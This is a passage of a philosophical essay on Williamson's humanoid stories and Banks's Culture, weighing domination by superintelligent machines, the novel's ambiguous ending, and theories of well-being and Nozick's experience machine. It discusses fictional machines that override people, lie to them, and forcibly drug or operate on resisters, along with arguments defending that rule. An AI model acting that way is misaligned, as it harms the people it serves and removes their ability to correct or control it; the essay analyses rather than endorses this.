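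One reader of the essay objected that, out of billions of people, somebody would want to become a Mind at once and would then overshadow everyone else. Yudkowsky's plan must either allow this or hold that person back because the others aren't ready, which is an odd reason to limit anyone's intelligence. The plan also seems to need a very powerful machine to set the pace.

That machine shows how Yudkowsky's complaint differs from Pettit's. Yudkowsky's is about significance, meaning how much a person's efforts matter to what happens. An unconscious superintelligence would leave people the main role, but if it could override them and they could not correct it, they would still live at its discretion, as they would under a stupid human tyrant who outshone none of them. If the people of Masaq' had a switch that really could turn off their Mind, it would still write better symphonies than Ziller,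 but it would no longer dominate them.

Yudkowsky's complaint fits Gay's case better than Pettit's does, because no vote or switch would have made her violin playing matter to her again. But it applies less widely than he suggests, because people don't always need to be the best, or to affect history, to care about something. Ziller, for example, keeps composing. The complaint is more convincing for people like Underhill, who wanted to support his family and not merely to keep busy.

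### Whether comfort can make up for lost autonomy

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that accepting a comfortable life under the machines would be a bad bargain even if the machines acted entirely in people's interests. As AI gets better at making decisions, those who decide for themselves will get worse results, so people will hand over more and more decisions. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over an adult's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for thirteen years while continuing to tour. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, and in 2021 she told the judge that she wanted her life back.

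Krook's central claim is that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. The paper lists this as one of its assumptions and supports it with the case of the happy slave. Before the American Civil War, the pro-slavery writer George Fitzhugh called the slaves of the South the happiest people in the world. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook agrees with Douglass and concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy.

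This is a sound reply to Fitzhugh, but it doesn't establish Krook's claim. If the slaves were miserable, they never received the happiness that was supposed to compensate them, so their case can't show that it would have been too little. They also suffered a great deal besides the loss of autonomy. Spears wasn't content either, since she asked for her life back. A fair test needs someone who has lost control and is happy anyway, without surgery. Aurora comes close on her first evening with the humanoid, and most people would probably say she had gained by the exchange.

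Taken literally, the claim gives autonomy absolute priority. Krook's example of driving makes this hard to believe. An insurance study that Krook cites found that Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Many people would happily give up driving for that much added safety. They would feel differently about another car Krook imagines, which refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because it is raining.

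A more modest claim is that comfort can't make up for losing control of the main decisions in one's life. This is plausible, and it is enough to condemn what happens in Two Rivers. But it gives little reason to object to the Culture, where people choose their own lovers, homes, risks and deaths.

Krook argues that people lose skills they stop using, and this does apply to the Culture. Krook reports early signs of such loss with AI. In a Microsoft survey of 319 office workers, those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. The answers were self-reported and show only a correlation, but losing skills through disuse is familiar, and it matters for anyone who hopes to take back control later. Nobody on Masaq' has ever run an Orbital, so if the Mind handed over all its powers, people would probably soon ask it to resume control.

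### Institutions, tyrants and the chance to leave

Pettit asks only that people share control equally, not that each of them can get her way. A society can meet this standard even if no ordinary citizen can overrule the institutions she depends on, such as a central bank or a supreme court, so the standard is less demanding than some readers will think. Someone who loses under such a system can put it down to tough luck, and need not suspect that a hostile or indifferent ruler is behind it.

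Existing institutions often meet even this standard poorly. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed European Union law on the right to collective action. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because too few governments supported it, not because it accepted the objection. Rost treats the case as a sign of how weak the formal check was. Still, the governments could refuse their support, and officials everywhere need people to staff their offices and obey their orders. The Minds don't need anybody's cooperation, so this reply reduces the contrast between the Culture and modern democracies but doesn't remove it.

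Another reply is that people need the Minds to protect them from one another. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that human societies have always suffered from people who seek glory through war, and that something like the Minds must guard against them. The war on Wing IV, which human governments fought, illustrates the harm people can do to one another.

Pettit would accept much of this. He thinks people need a state to stop them from dominating each other, and he asks who will guard them against the state. Needing a guardian doesn't mean that nobody should be able to correct it. But the reply does raise a real problem, because a would-be emperor could gain any control that people have over the Minds. Somebody who had lived through the war on Wing IV might reasonably prefer the Minds' discretion to a human majority's. That person would still be dominated, but would have a reason to accept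 domination as the lesser danger.

The chance to leave is more promising. Pettit includes divorce among the protections against domination, because a husband has less power over a wife who can leave him. The humanoids give people no such protection, since they follow anyone who flees, as they followed Sledge. In the Culture, people who dislike one Mind can move to another's ship or Orbital, and those who dislike them all can leave for another civilisation. When the Idiran war began, a faction that objected to fighting broke away.

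This considerably reduces the power of any particular Mind. It reduces the power of the Minds as a group less, because people travel between the stars in ships that Minds run. A court that the husband doesn't control enforces a wife's right to divorce, but Linter could stay on Earth as an ordinary man because his ship agreed to let him.

The last reply rejects Pettit's idea altogether. If a Mind never interferes with somebody, it is hard to see how it has wronged them. Pettit quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley, who thought that an absolute government might be "no less free than the purest democracy". More recently, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that unused power matters only because its holder might use it. On their view, the slave with a kind master is unfree mainly because masters change their minds, and a power that nobody would ever use takes away almost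 no freedom.

The slave example is less decisive here because a slave's master holds a legal title that he could give up tomorrow, and he wrongs the slave by keeping it. A Mind can't so easily stop being cleverer than everyone else. It could perhaps give people a switch, but until it does, they are in its power, and this may not be its fault. Pettit's account allows for this, since his doorkeeper may wish he had no such power. Being dominated can therefore be bad even when nobody has done anything wrong.

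Even so, the power to overrule one's rulers can't be the only thing that matters. If it were, Aurora would have no reason to prefer a Mind to the humanoids, and she has several, such as being able to use her own kitchen. Pettit says that freedom from interference is relevant when comparing two regimes that do equally well or badly on domination. People can't overrule their machines in Two Rivers or on an Orbital, so Aurora would have to choose between the two places on other grounds.

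## The case for the humanoids and the ending of the 1949 novel

Aurora would probably choose the Orbital, but nobody in Two Rivers could offer her one. She could only compare life under the humanoids with her earlier life of debts, lodgers and scrubbing floors. Some people would tell her to accept the humanoids and be grateful. On this fourth view, the humanoids' rule is acceptable as it stands, because people looked after themselves worse.

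### Peace, food and an end to work

Williamson gave the humanoids their best arguments in *The Humanoids*, which is set about ninety years after the story, on a planet close to destroying itself. A republic there is in an arms race with rival human colonists, the Triplanet Powers. The republic's leaders are discussing the crisis when the old president's military aide, Major Steel, pulls off his disguise to reveal that he is a humanoid.

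*The Humanoids* (Williamson, 1949) again treats the takeover partly as comedy. The defence minister objects that the law protects workers from competition by machines, and that an election is coming. The chief of staff shouts for somebody to seize the humanoid, then knocks over his glass of water. The humanoid sets the glass upright before any water spills and holds it to his lips. It promises to remove war, poverty, toil and crime, as well as class distinctions, since nobody will have to work.

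Its terms require both sides to open their spaceports, let humanoids monitor their communications and inspect their bases, and then hand over all their weapons on an agreed date. Governments in Williamson's own time could not manage this. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first. The humanoids can disarm both sides together without either having to trust the other, because neither side can resist them.

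The humanoids would also feed people the republic neglects. The novel first appeared as a three-part serial called "... And Searching Mind". Its opening instalment, in Astounding (1948), begins with a hungry girl of about nine standing barefoot on hot asphalt outside a military observatory. Her society neglects her although it can pay for secret weapons and a steel fence to guard them. The police had shut her up in "a big dark house with bad smells and iron windows".

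Even Clay Forester, the physicist who runs the observatory and its secret weapons project, has less freedom than his rank suggests. He has ulcers and hardly sees his wife, Ruth. One morning he wants to show her some tenderness, but he hurries off because "the project was something he couldn't abandon". The republic is losing its freedom too. The novel describes it as "already sacrificing democracy as it armed itself desperately", a line quoted in a reader's review on Worlds Without End. A defender of the humanoids can therefore argue that they take away much less freedom than their critics suppose.

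How much people should give up for safety depends on how likely the war is. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that kills everyone. A woman who would otherwise live another 70 years can then expect to live about 50. If the humanoids remove the danger, she gains by accepting them as long as a year in their care is worth more than about 71 per cent of a free year. Without the humanoids, people would be alive on the planet for an average of only about 99 of the next thousand years. Somebody who cares equally about later generations should accept the humanoids even if a year under them is worth only a tenth of a free one. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the two thresholds rise to about 97 per cent and 63 per cent.

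Anyone who accepts the bargain on these grounds must believe that war is likely, that nothing milder would prevent it, that survival can outweigh freedom, and that an idle, supervised life is still worth living. Sledge thought such a life was worse than death, so no risk of war would have persuaded him. We can't assume that the people of Wing IV disagreed with him just because they went on living, since the humanoids kept every means of suicide out of their reach.

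She could doubt that the happiness surgery produces is worth having and still make this argument. Even if she counted everyone the humanoids operate on as dead, she could prefer the humanoids to a war that kills everyone on the planet. But the argument would then depend on how many people they operate on, and they told Sledge that such operations were common.

Even if all this is true, ending war doesn't require most of what the humanoids do. The terms they offer the president deal with ships, bases and weapons. Those terms don't justify taking away Aurora's novels or Underhill's doorknobs, so a critic could accept the inspectors and refuse the rest.

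The best answer to this critic is that Sledge built a planet-destroying weapon on a kitchen table. If people can do this, somebody has to watch private flats and restrict physics as well as confiscate missiles. The humanoids restrict physics when they stop Forester's research. The danger of war can therefore justify much more supervision than the critic would like. But it can't justify a ban on cooking, and the humanoids never offer peace without such a ban.

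Their peace is also permanent. People usually value survival partly because survivors may later recover what they gave up, as citizens expect to get their liberties back after a war. Nobody can amend the Prime Directive, so people under the humanoids can't expect to recover their freedom unless the humanoids intend to let them go. The novel's ending matters to the argument because some readers think the humanoids do intend this.

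### Forester's revolt

The humanoids soon forbid tobacco, alcohol, human drivers and anything else that might hurt somebody. They give the Foresters a palatial house. When Ruth complains of boredom, they give her euphoride, a drug that removes her memories and leaves her cheerful and childlike. Williamson said in a 1983 interview with the historian John C. Tibbetts, which Tibbetts published in *Wonder's Child*, that the drug turned people who resisted into "a kind of childlike robot".

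Euphoride replaces the brain surgery used in the story and makes the threat more domestic. The humanoids operated on Sledge after he tried to destroy them, whereas they drug Ruth when she has only said that she is bored. Ruth later recovers from the drug, so unlike Sledge she can form an opinion of the humanoids with a clear mind. She leaves Forester for Frank Ironsmith, a mathematician from the observatory who gets on well with the humanoids and lives under none of their restrictions.

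Forester joins a handful of rebels led by Mark White. Each of White's followers has some mental power that the humanoids lack, such as telepathy. The girl at the gate, Jane Carter, is one of them, and she can move instantly to any place she thinks of, including other planets. She and Forester set out for Wing IV to reach the humanoids' central brain and change their orders. (In the serial, Jane was called Dawn Hall and Forester was called Claypool.)

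### The clause about freedom

Sledge had wanted to amend the Directive so that people could risk their own lives, but the rebels want a broader change. Anders Monsen (2007) quoted their new clause in a review of the novel for *Prometheus*, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society. Under it, the humanoids "cannot serve or defend any man except at his own command", and they may not "restrain any man against his will, for men must be free".

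This would let Aurora use her kitchen and Underhill open his own doors, and it would have prevented the operation on Sledge. But it makes no exception for people who can't give a command, or for people who want to hurt somebody else.

| Situation | Under the Directive | With the rebels' clause |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora wants to cook | The humanoids stop her | They let her |
| A small child falls into a pond | They pull the child out | They can't help unless the child tells them to |
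| A man aims a gun at Sledge | They seize the man and operate on him | They may shield Sledge if he asks, but may not hold the man |
| A government builds a weapon that can destroy a planet | They take it away | They may not restrain the people who build or fire it |

The second row extends Sledge's exemption to everyone, so anyone who collapsed as he did could lie there without help. A parent might be able to command help on a child's behalf, but the rebels' wording doesn't provide for this.

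The last two rows are worse because they bring back the danger that the inventor built the humanoids to remove. A surprise attack would leave a people no time to ask for protection, though one that had already asked might be safe behind machines quick enough to catch a falling glass.

The clause might even make the humanoids into weapons. They must still serve and obey, and their duty to guard the victim has always stopped them from obeying a murderer. Under the clause, they can't defend a victim who has given them no command. If a general orders them to build a bomb, they are still bound to obey him but no longer have a duty to guard the people asleep in the city he wants to destroy. A cautious humanoid might decide that "Guard Men from Harm" still forbids it to take part. The wording doesn't settle the point, and the humanoids have interpreted loose wording badly before.

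A safer clause, close to Mill's rule, would forbid the humanoids to restrain anyone except to stop him from harming an unwilling person, and would let them rescue anyone unable to speak. But because the humanoids count unhappiness as harm, they could still take Aurora's kitchen away on the grounds that her cooking worries her husband. The rebels may have left out any exception because they expected the humanoids to stretch it, which would make their clause less careless than it looks. In that case, they would have had to choose between machines that interfere with everyone and machines that can't stop a war.

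### What happens at the end

The clause never takes effect. In an interview with Williamson, McCaffery asked about the robots being "defeated by psi powers", but in the novel the robots win. With Ironsmith's help, they have almost finished a second central brain, which uses the same kind of force as the rebels' mental powers. They capture White and the others and forcibly alter their minds.

Forester discovers that he too has a mental power. He can rearrange matter and make food, air or buildings by thinking of them. He and Jane nearly destroy the new brain three times. He learns that Ruth has gone to Ironsmith, and that he can't use his power out of hatred or to destroy. The humanoids' inventor, an old man whom the novel calls Mansfield instead of Sledge, then kindly explains why the humanoids are right. Forester remains unconvinced, so the humanoids treat him against his will.

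He wakes decades later feeling well and sees no reason to resist. White is with him and now admires the humanoids. Jane is leaving for the Andromeda galaxy to choose new planets for people and humanoids to settle.

Readers disagree about whether this ending is a happy one. Stoddard thinks it can be read either as favouring the humanoids or as grim irony, like the end of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the rebel Winston Smith comes to love the dictator after being tortured. Monsen also thought of Orwell and called the ending "a sort of depressing ambiguity", though he believed it made the book more memorable. Orwell's novel came out in June 1949, after the serial, so Williamson can't have borrowed the idea from it.

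A good deal of evidence supports the sincere reading. *Astounding* told readers in its introduction to the serial that the end of human striving "was precisely what man needed—though he hated it!" The titles of the story and the serial together read "With Folded Hands ... And Searching Mind", which suggests that people whose hands are idle will start to develop their minds. SF Encyclopedia's *Williamson, Jack* finds a similar idea in the novel, that the humanoids are contriving to make people "transcend their condition". The characters also end up with something to do. Jane, who started out hungry and barefoot, is choosing worlds in another galaxy, which is a better use of her time than anything Gay was offered in Two Rivers.

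The plot also favours the humanoids even before anyone alters Forester's mind. His power works when he makes things and fails when he tries to destroy the brain. If this is a law of nature in the novel, his revolt conflicts with it. Mansfield defends the machines in person, whereas in the earlier story their inventor spent fifty years trying to stop them.

The ironic reading rests mainly on the fact that the humanoids change Forester's mind by force after failing to persuade him. His later approval is no evidence that they were right, because he would approve after the treatment either way. The same applies to White. Sledge was just as pleased after his operation, and nobody supposes that Williamson meant Sledge's pleasure to vindicate the humanoids. An ironic reader can also suspect that Forester's power failed because of his new brain, not because of a law of nature.

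Forester's thoughts in the last chapter cannot settle the question, so readers have to rely on the earlier chapters or on Williamson's comments on the book.

### Williamson, Campbell and the ending

Williamson told McCaffery that he had planned a tragedy. The humanoids would learn the mental powers and use them "to completely brainwash the human beings", and the last scene would be told by people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. This plan fits the ironic reading, and most of it is in the printed book. But he thought the result was "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". He saw reviews from about fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers had understood the ending the same way.

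He was less critical of himself with Tibbetts, saying that ambiguity "is not really bad" and that the original story had "said the same thing more effectively". If he thought the two works made the same point, he can hardly have meant the novel to recommend the humanoids. He told Tibbetts that they removed the danger of war between planets but threatened people with complete mental and physical stagnation.

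John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding*, had no part in the original story, but he accepted it and asked for a sequel. He also pointed Williamson towards Joseph Rhine, a Duke University researcher who believed he had found evidence for telepathy and other mental powers. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and was half persuaded for a few days. When McCaffery asked whether the powers in the conclusion came from Campbell, Williamson said yes.

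This may explain why the ending supports two readings. Campbell was intrigued by the idea that people might develop such powers, and a novel built around them naturally reads as a story of human progress. Williamson doubted that anything could destroy a perfect machine, so he had the machines acquire the powers too. The same discovery then lets people cross the universe and lets the humanoids control what people think. Williamson did not give this explanation himself, but it fits what he said about his and Campbell's interests.

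The interviews are imperfect evidence because they record what Williamson thought some 35 years after he wrote the book. McCaffery published his in 1991, but the conversations took place in the mid-1980s, close to the one with Tibbetts. The magazine's introduction dates from 1948, but nothing shows that Williamson wrote it, and magazine editors often wrote their own introductions to stories. His detailed account of his plan is stronger evidence of what he meant than a line designed to sell the first instalment.

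Williamson also believed some of what the humanoids believe. He told McCaffery that people inherit aggressive instincts and that nuclear weapons might let them end evolution permanently. He considered himself closer to Hobbes, who thought people need a powerful ruler to keep the peace, than to Rousseau, who thought them naturally good. He said total freedom could be as dangerous as total control. He expected societies that put the public good before the individual to shape the future, though he valued individual freedom and regretted the prospect. He could therefore have drawn on his own opinions for much of Mansfield's defence of the humanoids and still considered their victory a tragedy.

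In 1980 Williamson tried an alternative in another sequel, *The Humanoid Touch*. According to SF Encyclopedia, it loses the earlier book's ambiguity. Its humanoids still make euphoria mandatory, but the reader can't perceive any euphoria. The sequel gave Williamson a second chance to say that the humanoids were helping people to grow up, but he apparently didn't say so.

The ironic reading therefore has better support as an account of what Williamson intended. The sincere reading still matters to the fourth view, because it describes a version of the humanoids' rule that might be worth defending, in which the humanoids look after people who would otherwise kill one another and let those people go when they are ready. Ironsmith is the novel's best evidence for this version.

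### Why Ironsmith goes free

Williamson took trouble to make Ironsmith likeable. In the first instalment, in Astounding, a sergeant at the observatory gate tells the barefoot girl about him. Ironsmith was a clerk there when the observatory's expensive calculating machines kept producing errors. The manufacturer sent an expert, Ruth, who found nothing wrong with the machines and advised the director, Forester, to let Ironsmith run them. He now does six times as much work as the staff he replaced, without mistakes. Ruth went out with Ironsmith until she married Forester, and Ironsmith didn't seem upset. The sergeant likes him because he never worries, but thinks he will never amount to much. Williamson adds that the sergeant didn't know Einstein had once been a clerk too.

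Ironsmith is clever, kind to children and free from ambition and resentment, while Forester is ill, overworked and building weapons. The humanoids restrict Forester and leave Ironsmith alone. A defender can say that they are not against freedom, because they restrict people who are dangerous to themselves and others, as parents restrict a child, and would free everyone who became as calm and sensible as Ironsmith.

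People already accept rules of this kind. A learner driver may not drive alone until he passes the test. Mill excluded children from his principle of liberty, along with what he called backward societies, which he compared to children. He thought a well-meaning despot might rule such societies for their own improvement. Mill worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India, and his exception shows how easily a ruler can decide that other adults are not grown up yet, as the humanoids do with nearly everybody.

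The freedoms the humanoids allow Ironsmith make their standard look suspicious. When the girl meets him, he is riding a rusty bicycle and carrying a pipe, and the sergeant remembers drinking beer with him. The humanoids forbid other people tobacco and alcohol because of the harm they do, but smoking harms a calm man's lungs as much as a nervous man's. They may think a mature person is entitled to take such risks, which would be a real concession to freedom. Or they may be rewarding a man who helps them. They could show which it is by freeing somebody who is calm, kind and sensible but thinks the humanoids should leave. Ironsmith's case can't settle the question, because he is helping to build their new brain.

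The main objection to treating the humanoids' rule as a kind of schooling is that they alone decide who is mature. A learner driver can find out what the test requires, complain to someone else if the examiner cheats him, and pass without admiring the examiner. Nobody in the novel can appeal against the humanoids' judgement, and the humanoids count any attempt to do so as failing their test.

The humanoids may also prevent people from ever maturing, much as Williamson's mother held him back by keeping him in his crib too long. Children learn to judge risks partly by taking small ones, which the humanoids don't allow. Jane had already crossed space and joined a rebellion before the humanoids got hold of her, which weakens any defense of them based on her becoming an explorer during her decades under their control. Ironsmith was twenty-six when the humanoids took over, so any maturity they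 found in him came from growing up in a world where he could ride a bicycle, drink beer and lose his girlfriend to his boss.

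## Whether happiness given by drugs or surgery is a benefit

The humanoids never operate on Ironsmith, but they drug or operate on many of the people who resist them. Their defenders and critics disagree about whether this benefits the patients. If it does, the humanoids can make up for almost anything they forbid, because they can always remove the unhappiness it causes. If it doesn't, they are injuring the people they are supposed to guard.

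### What Sledge's words are worth

In the text that Silverberg reprinted, Sledge never says that he is happy. He says that he feels a lot better, that his old headache has almost gone and that the humanoids are wonderful, and then he falls asleep. The humanoid driving Underhill home calls him "very happy", but the humanoids have just lied about a tumour. Underhill silently agrees with it. His opinion is worth more than the humanoid's, since he hates the operation and would rather believe the opposite. But a minute later, out of terror, he calls himself perfectly happy too, so people in Two Rivers may say they are happy because they are content or because they are afraid.

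If Sledge means what he says, his words are fair evidence of his mood but poor evidence that he is better off than before, because he can't remember his earlier life well enough to compare the two. He may even be grateful for the cure of an illness he never had, since Underhill had never heard about any headaches.

Part of the treatment helped Sledge. The day after his collapse, his colour is healthy and his voice is strong. But the humanoids could presumably have treated his heart and left his memory alone, so the brain surgery needs a separate justification. It wasn't needed to protect other people. Before anybody operates, a humanoid announces that the danger to the Prime Directive "is ended, now", because the Central has a shield against Sledge's beam. Anyone who defends the surgery therefore has to argue that it was good for him.

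With a sound heart and his memory intact, Sledge would have known that his last attempt had failed and that his mathematics had once helped to kill a planet. A defender of the surgery can reasonably ask why an old man should live with that knowledge for the rest of his life when a surgeon could remove it.

### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how good a life is for the person living it. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, which imply different conclusions about whether Sledge's happiness benefits him.

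On the simplest kind of theory about well-being, what does not affect our consciousness can't be good or bad for us, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* puts it. The best-known version is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. A hedonist should call the operation a success as long as the contentment lasts. For a hedonist, Sledge's discoveries were good for him only through the feelings they gave him, and for fifty years those were mostly guilt and fear.

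Other philosophers think that a life goes well when the person gets what he wants. He has to get the thing itself, not just believe he has it, so a man who wants a faithful wife is worse off with an unfaithful one even if he never finds out. Sledge never got what he wanted before the operation, but he has what he wants now, so whether the operation helped him depends on whether his earlier or his present wishes count.

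Parfit's remaining kind of theory is the objective list theory, which holds that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Such lists usually include knowledge, achievement and friendship as well as pleasure. The surgeons gave Sledge some pleasure, but they took away his knowledge of a science he had founded and of the truth about his own life. They couldn't undo his achievements, since he had still invented the humanoids, but they left him unable to add to those achievements or correct them. Most people who hold this view would say that he lost more than he gained, though someone who gave pleasure enough weight, and thought his guilt had been bad enough for him, could disagree.

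All three accounts assume that the man in the hospital bed is the man who collapsed in the flat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry, raised by the philosophers Ben Bramble and Christopher Belshaw, that if an imaginary machine erases enough of someone's memories, the person who went in may not be the one who enjoys the result. Sledge still recognises Underhill and has his own deep voice, so he is probably the same man. If he isn't, the operation did the old Sledge no good, because he died in the flat and someone else woke up in his body.

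### Earlier wishes and implanted ones

On the desire account, whether the operation is a benefit depends on which desires count. If only a person's present desires counted, it would be far too easy to benefit people. Parfit imagined giving people a free lifetime supply of a drug that brings no pleasure but makes them wake every morning with a strong desire for another injection. They would have thousands of satisfied desires, yet hardly anybody thinks the drug would improve their lives. The humanoids could likewise satisfy every desire of a patient who wanted only to lie still.

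Counting only a person's earlier wishes doesn't work either, because a man who marries at thirty isn't harmed just because he swore at six that he never would.

A better rule would depend on how the wish changed. Sledge's tour of Wing IV turned him against the humanoids, and he would have given his reason to anybody who asked. Surgeons then made him like them again by removing what he had learned on the tour, which caused the change without giving him a reason for it.

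This can't be the whole rule, because good medicine can also change what people want without persuading them. A severely depressed woman may want nothing until a drug starts to work, and we don't dismiss her new interest in her friends just because a drug produced it. But she usually remembers being ill, knows what she took, and can decide whether she is glad she took it. Sledge could do this only if somebody told him the truth. The humanoids tell him that he had a tumour, which suggests that they don't expect him to stay content if he learns what they did.

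People can also lose a wish without surgery. An *adaptive preference* is a wish shaped to fit what a person is allowed or able to have. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster meant a change that happens without the person noticing, because it hurts to keep wanting something out of reach. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less and from manipulation by others. In this narrower sense, Sledge's new wishes are not adaptive, because surgeons gave them to him. Aurora would be a true case if, after some years without a kitchen, she said she had never much liked cooking.

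Elster also suggested a test for telling an adaptive preference from a real change of taste. If the branch dropped within reach, the fox would probably want the grapes again, but a fox that had tasted them and found them sour would not. The humanoids could try this test with Aurora by giving her the kitchen back for a month. It would show nothing about Sledge, who could be free to leave the hospital and still not want to. The surgery suppresses the evidence of what he lost much more thoroughly than resignation would.

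In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described badly malnourished women she had met in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them about their situation, after which they began to demand better. Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people have what they need, and proposed a list of things that everyone should be able to do, such as live in good health, learn, play and have some control over their surroundings.

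A humanoid might welcome this argument, since it also distrusts people's wishes and believes it knows what is good for them. But Nussbaum's list consists of opportunities, which people may decline. She wanted everyone to have enough food, for example, but thought they should still be free to fast. The women in Andhra Pradesh also changed their minds because they learned something, as Sledge did on his tour.

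### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism uses a machine that is in some ways gentler than the humanoids' surgery. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. The machine can give them any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and while they are in it they believe it is really happening. He asked whether they should plug in for life. In a 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy offer everybody a machine, so nobody has to stay out to look after other people, and users forget that they chose to enter.

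The machine convinces a woman who has written nothing that she is a novelist, whereas the surgery convinces Sledge, who invented the humanoids, that he invented nothing. She has the better time, because she at least feels busy. But Sledge is mistaken about less of his present life, since his bed and his visitor are real.

Nozick expected most people to refuse the machine, and many philosophers have taken their refusal as decisive against hedonism. If only experiences mattered, a machine with better ones would be the obvious choice. The argument is that people care about reality, and that the best explanation is that reality is worth caring about. The refusals don't prove this, because people can be wrong about what is good for them, and the argument fails if something else explains the refusals better.

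### Experiments on the machine

The leading alternative is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, tested it by reversing the story. The Chronicle of Higher Education described his version, in which a stranger tells people that they have been in a machine all their lives and offers to unplug them. Some students heard nothing about their real lives, some heard that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others heard that they were rich artists in Monaco.

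*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Dan Weijers, 2013) tested Nozick's original thought experiment alongside a version meant to be free of bias. In the new version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half outside it without knowing, and has enjoyed his time in the machine far more. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a set of conference slides, looked at whether people refuse the machine because they would miss their families.

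| Study | People asked | The choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine or stay out | 84% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 54% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for riches in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | About 80 students | Boris, happier in the machine | 45% |
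| Rowland | 81 people online | Boris, equally happy in either | 90% |
| Weijers (2018) | 140 people online | Enter a machine alone | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | 101 people online | The same, but family and friends have entered their own | 32% |

De Brigard's results seem to count against Nozick, because far fewer people chose reality when they had to leave the machine to get it. But each group was small, and a single student made the difference between 54 and 50 per cent. Rowland also points out that the reversal doesn't remove status quo bias, because the machine becomes the status quo and the bias then favours staying in it. De Brigard has since suggested, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), that a dislike of risk may influence the answers too.

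Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's experience machine, but by his later figures it plays a smaller part. His 2018 slides list how much the answers changed at each step from Nozick's story to Boris's. Rewriting the story to remove distractions cut the refusals by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself cut them by another 12, and saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine cut them by 12 more. Only this last step deals purely with the status quo, and it accounts for about a seventh of the original 84 per cent. Even if choosing for a stranger worked entirely by weakening the same bias, the two steps together would explain less than a third of the original refusals. About 45 per cent of people still chose reality for Boris, although he would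 enjoy it much less.

Some of what looks like bias may also be love for family and friends, since entering or leaving a machine means leaving everyone one has ever known. When Weijers told people that their families and friends had already gone into machines of their own, the share who would enter one rose from 42 to 68 per cent, even though they would meet only imitations of their families and friends inside. Many people who refuse Nozick's offer seem to care more about their own families than about reality in general.

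About a third of those who refused the machine in Weijers's test gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, for example that the machine might break down. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent such mistakes. Löhr (2018) also tested philosophers in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality made them, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

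Rowland's result is the best evidence that reality matters. When both lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one for Boris, and nearly all the others had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which critics consider a serious mistake. Rowland replies that people who thought so would have split about evenly, and that only one of the 73 mentioned this view. But when happiness is equal, choosing reality sacrifices none of it, so even a convinced hedonist with a slight doubt might choose it. The study therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. In De Brigard's prisoner case, 21 of 24 people would rather keep a pleasant illusion, which suggests that the weight is limited.

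Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill. The pill makes people feel wonderful but doesn't change their view of the world, so they can still see their real friends and know what they have done. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of people accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. Sledge's treatment also improved his mood, but it took away knowledge that the pill would have left him. The survey therefore gives some support for the humanoids making people happier, but rather less for them making people forget.

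None of this settles what is good for a particular person. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions the common assumption among philosophers that Nozick's machine is a problem for hedonism but not for desire theories. They reason that most people want a real life and would not get one inside. But about one in six of Weijers's students would have entered the machine, and if that is what they most want, a desire theory implies that they would be better off there. A critic of the humanoids can accept this and still object that the humanoids give the other five in six the same treatment.

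### The Culture's drug glands

People in the Culture have something close to Hindriks and Douven's pill in their drug glands. Banks's characters call using these glands "glanding". The drugs include Calm, Snap and Sharp Blue, which is for solving problems. They aren't addictive and do no lasting damage.

A woman who glands Calm before a difficult conversation may feel much as Sledge does in his hospital bed. But she chose the drug, she knows why she feels calm, and she still remembers what was worrying her. When it wears off in a few hours, she can judge in her ordinary state of mind whether taking it was a good idea, and she need not take it again if it wasn't. Sledge can't judge his operation this way, because it removed what he would need to do so.

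The Culture's drug glands do carry a similar risk. If a citizen took Calm whenever a Mind annoyed her, she would be suppressing her own discontent, as the humanoids do to people on a larger scale, and she might never find out that her complaint was justified. If she took it all day, she would never return to an ordinary state of mind in which to judge it. Banks's hope that widespread drug use would serve as a warning relies on somebody noticing and caring. People also inherit the glands without agreeing to have them, but this matters less because nothing makes anyone use them.

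### Whether consent makes the difference

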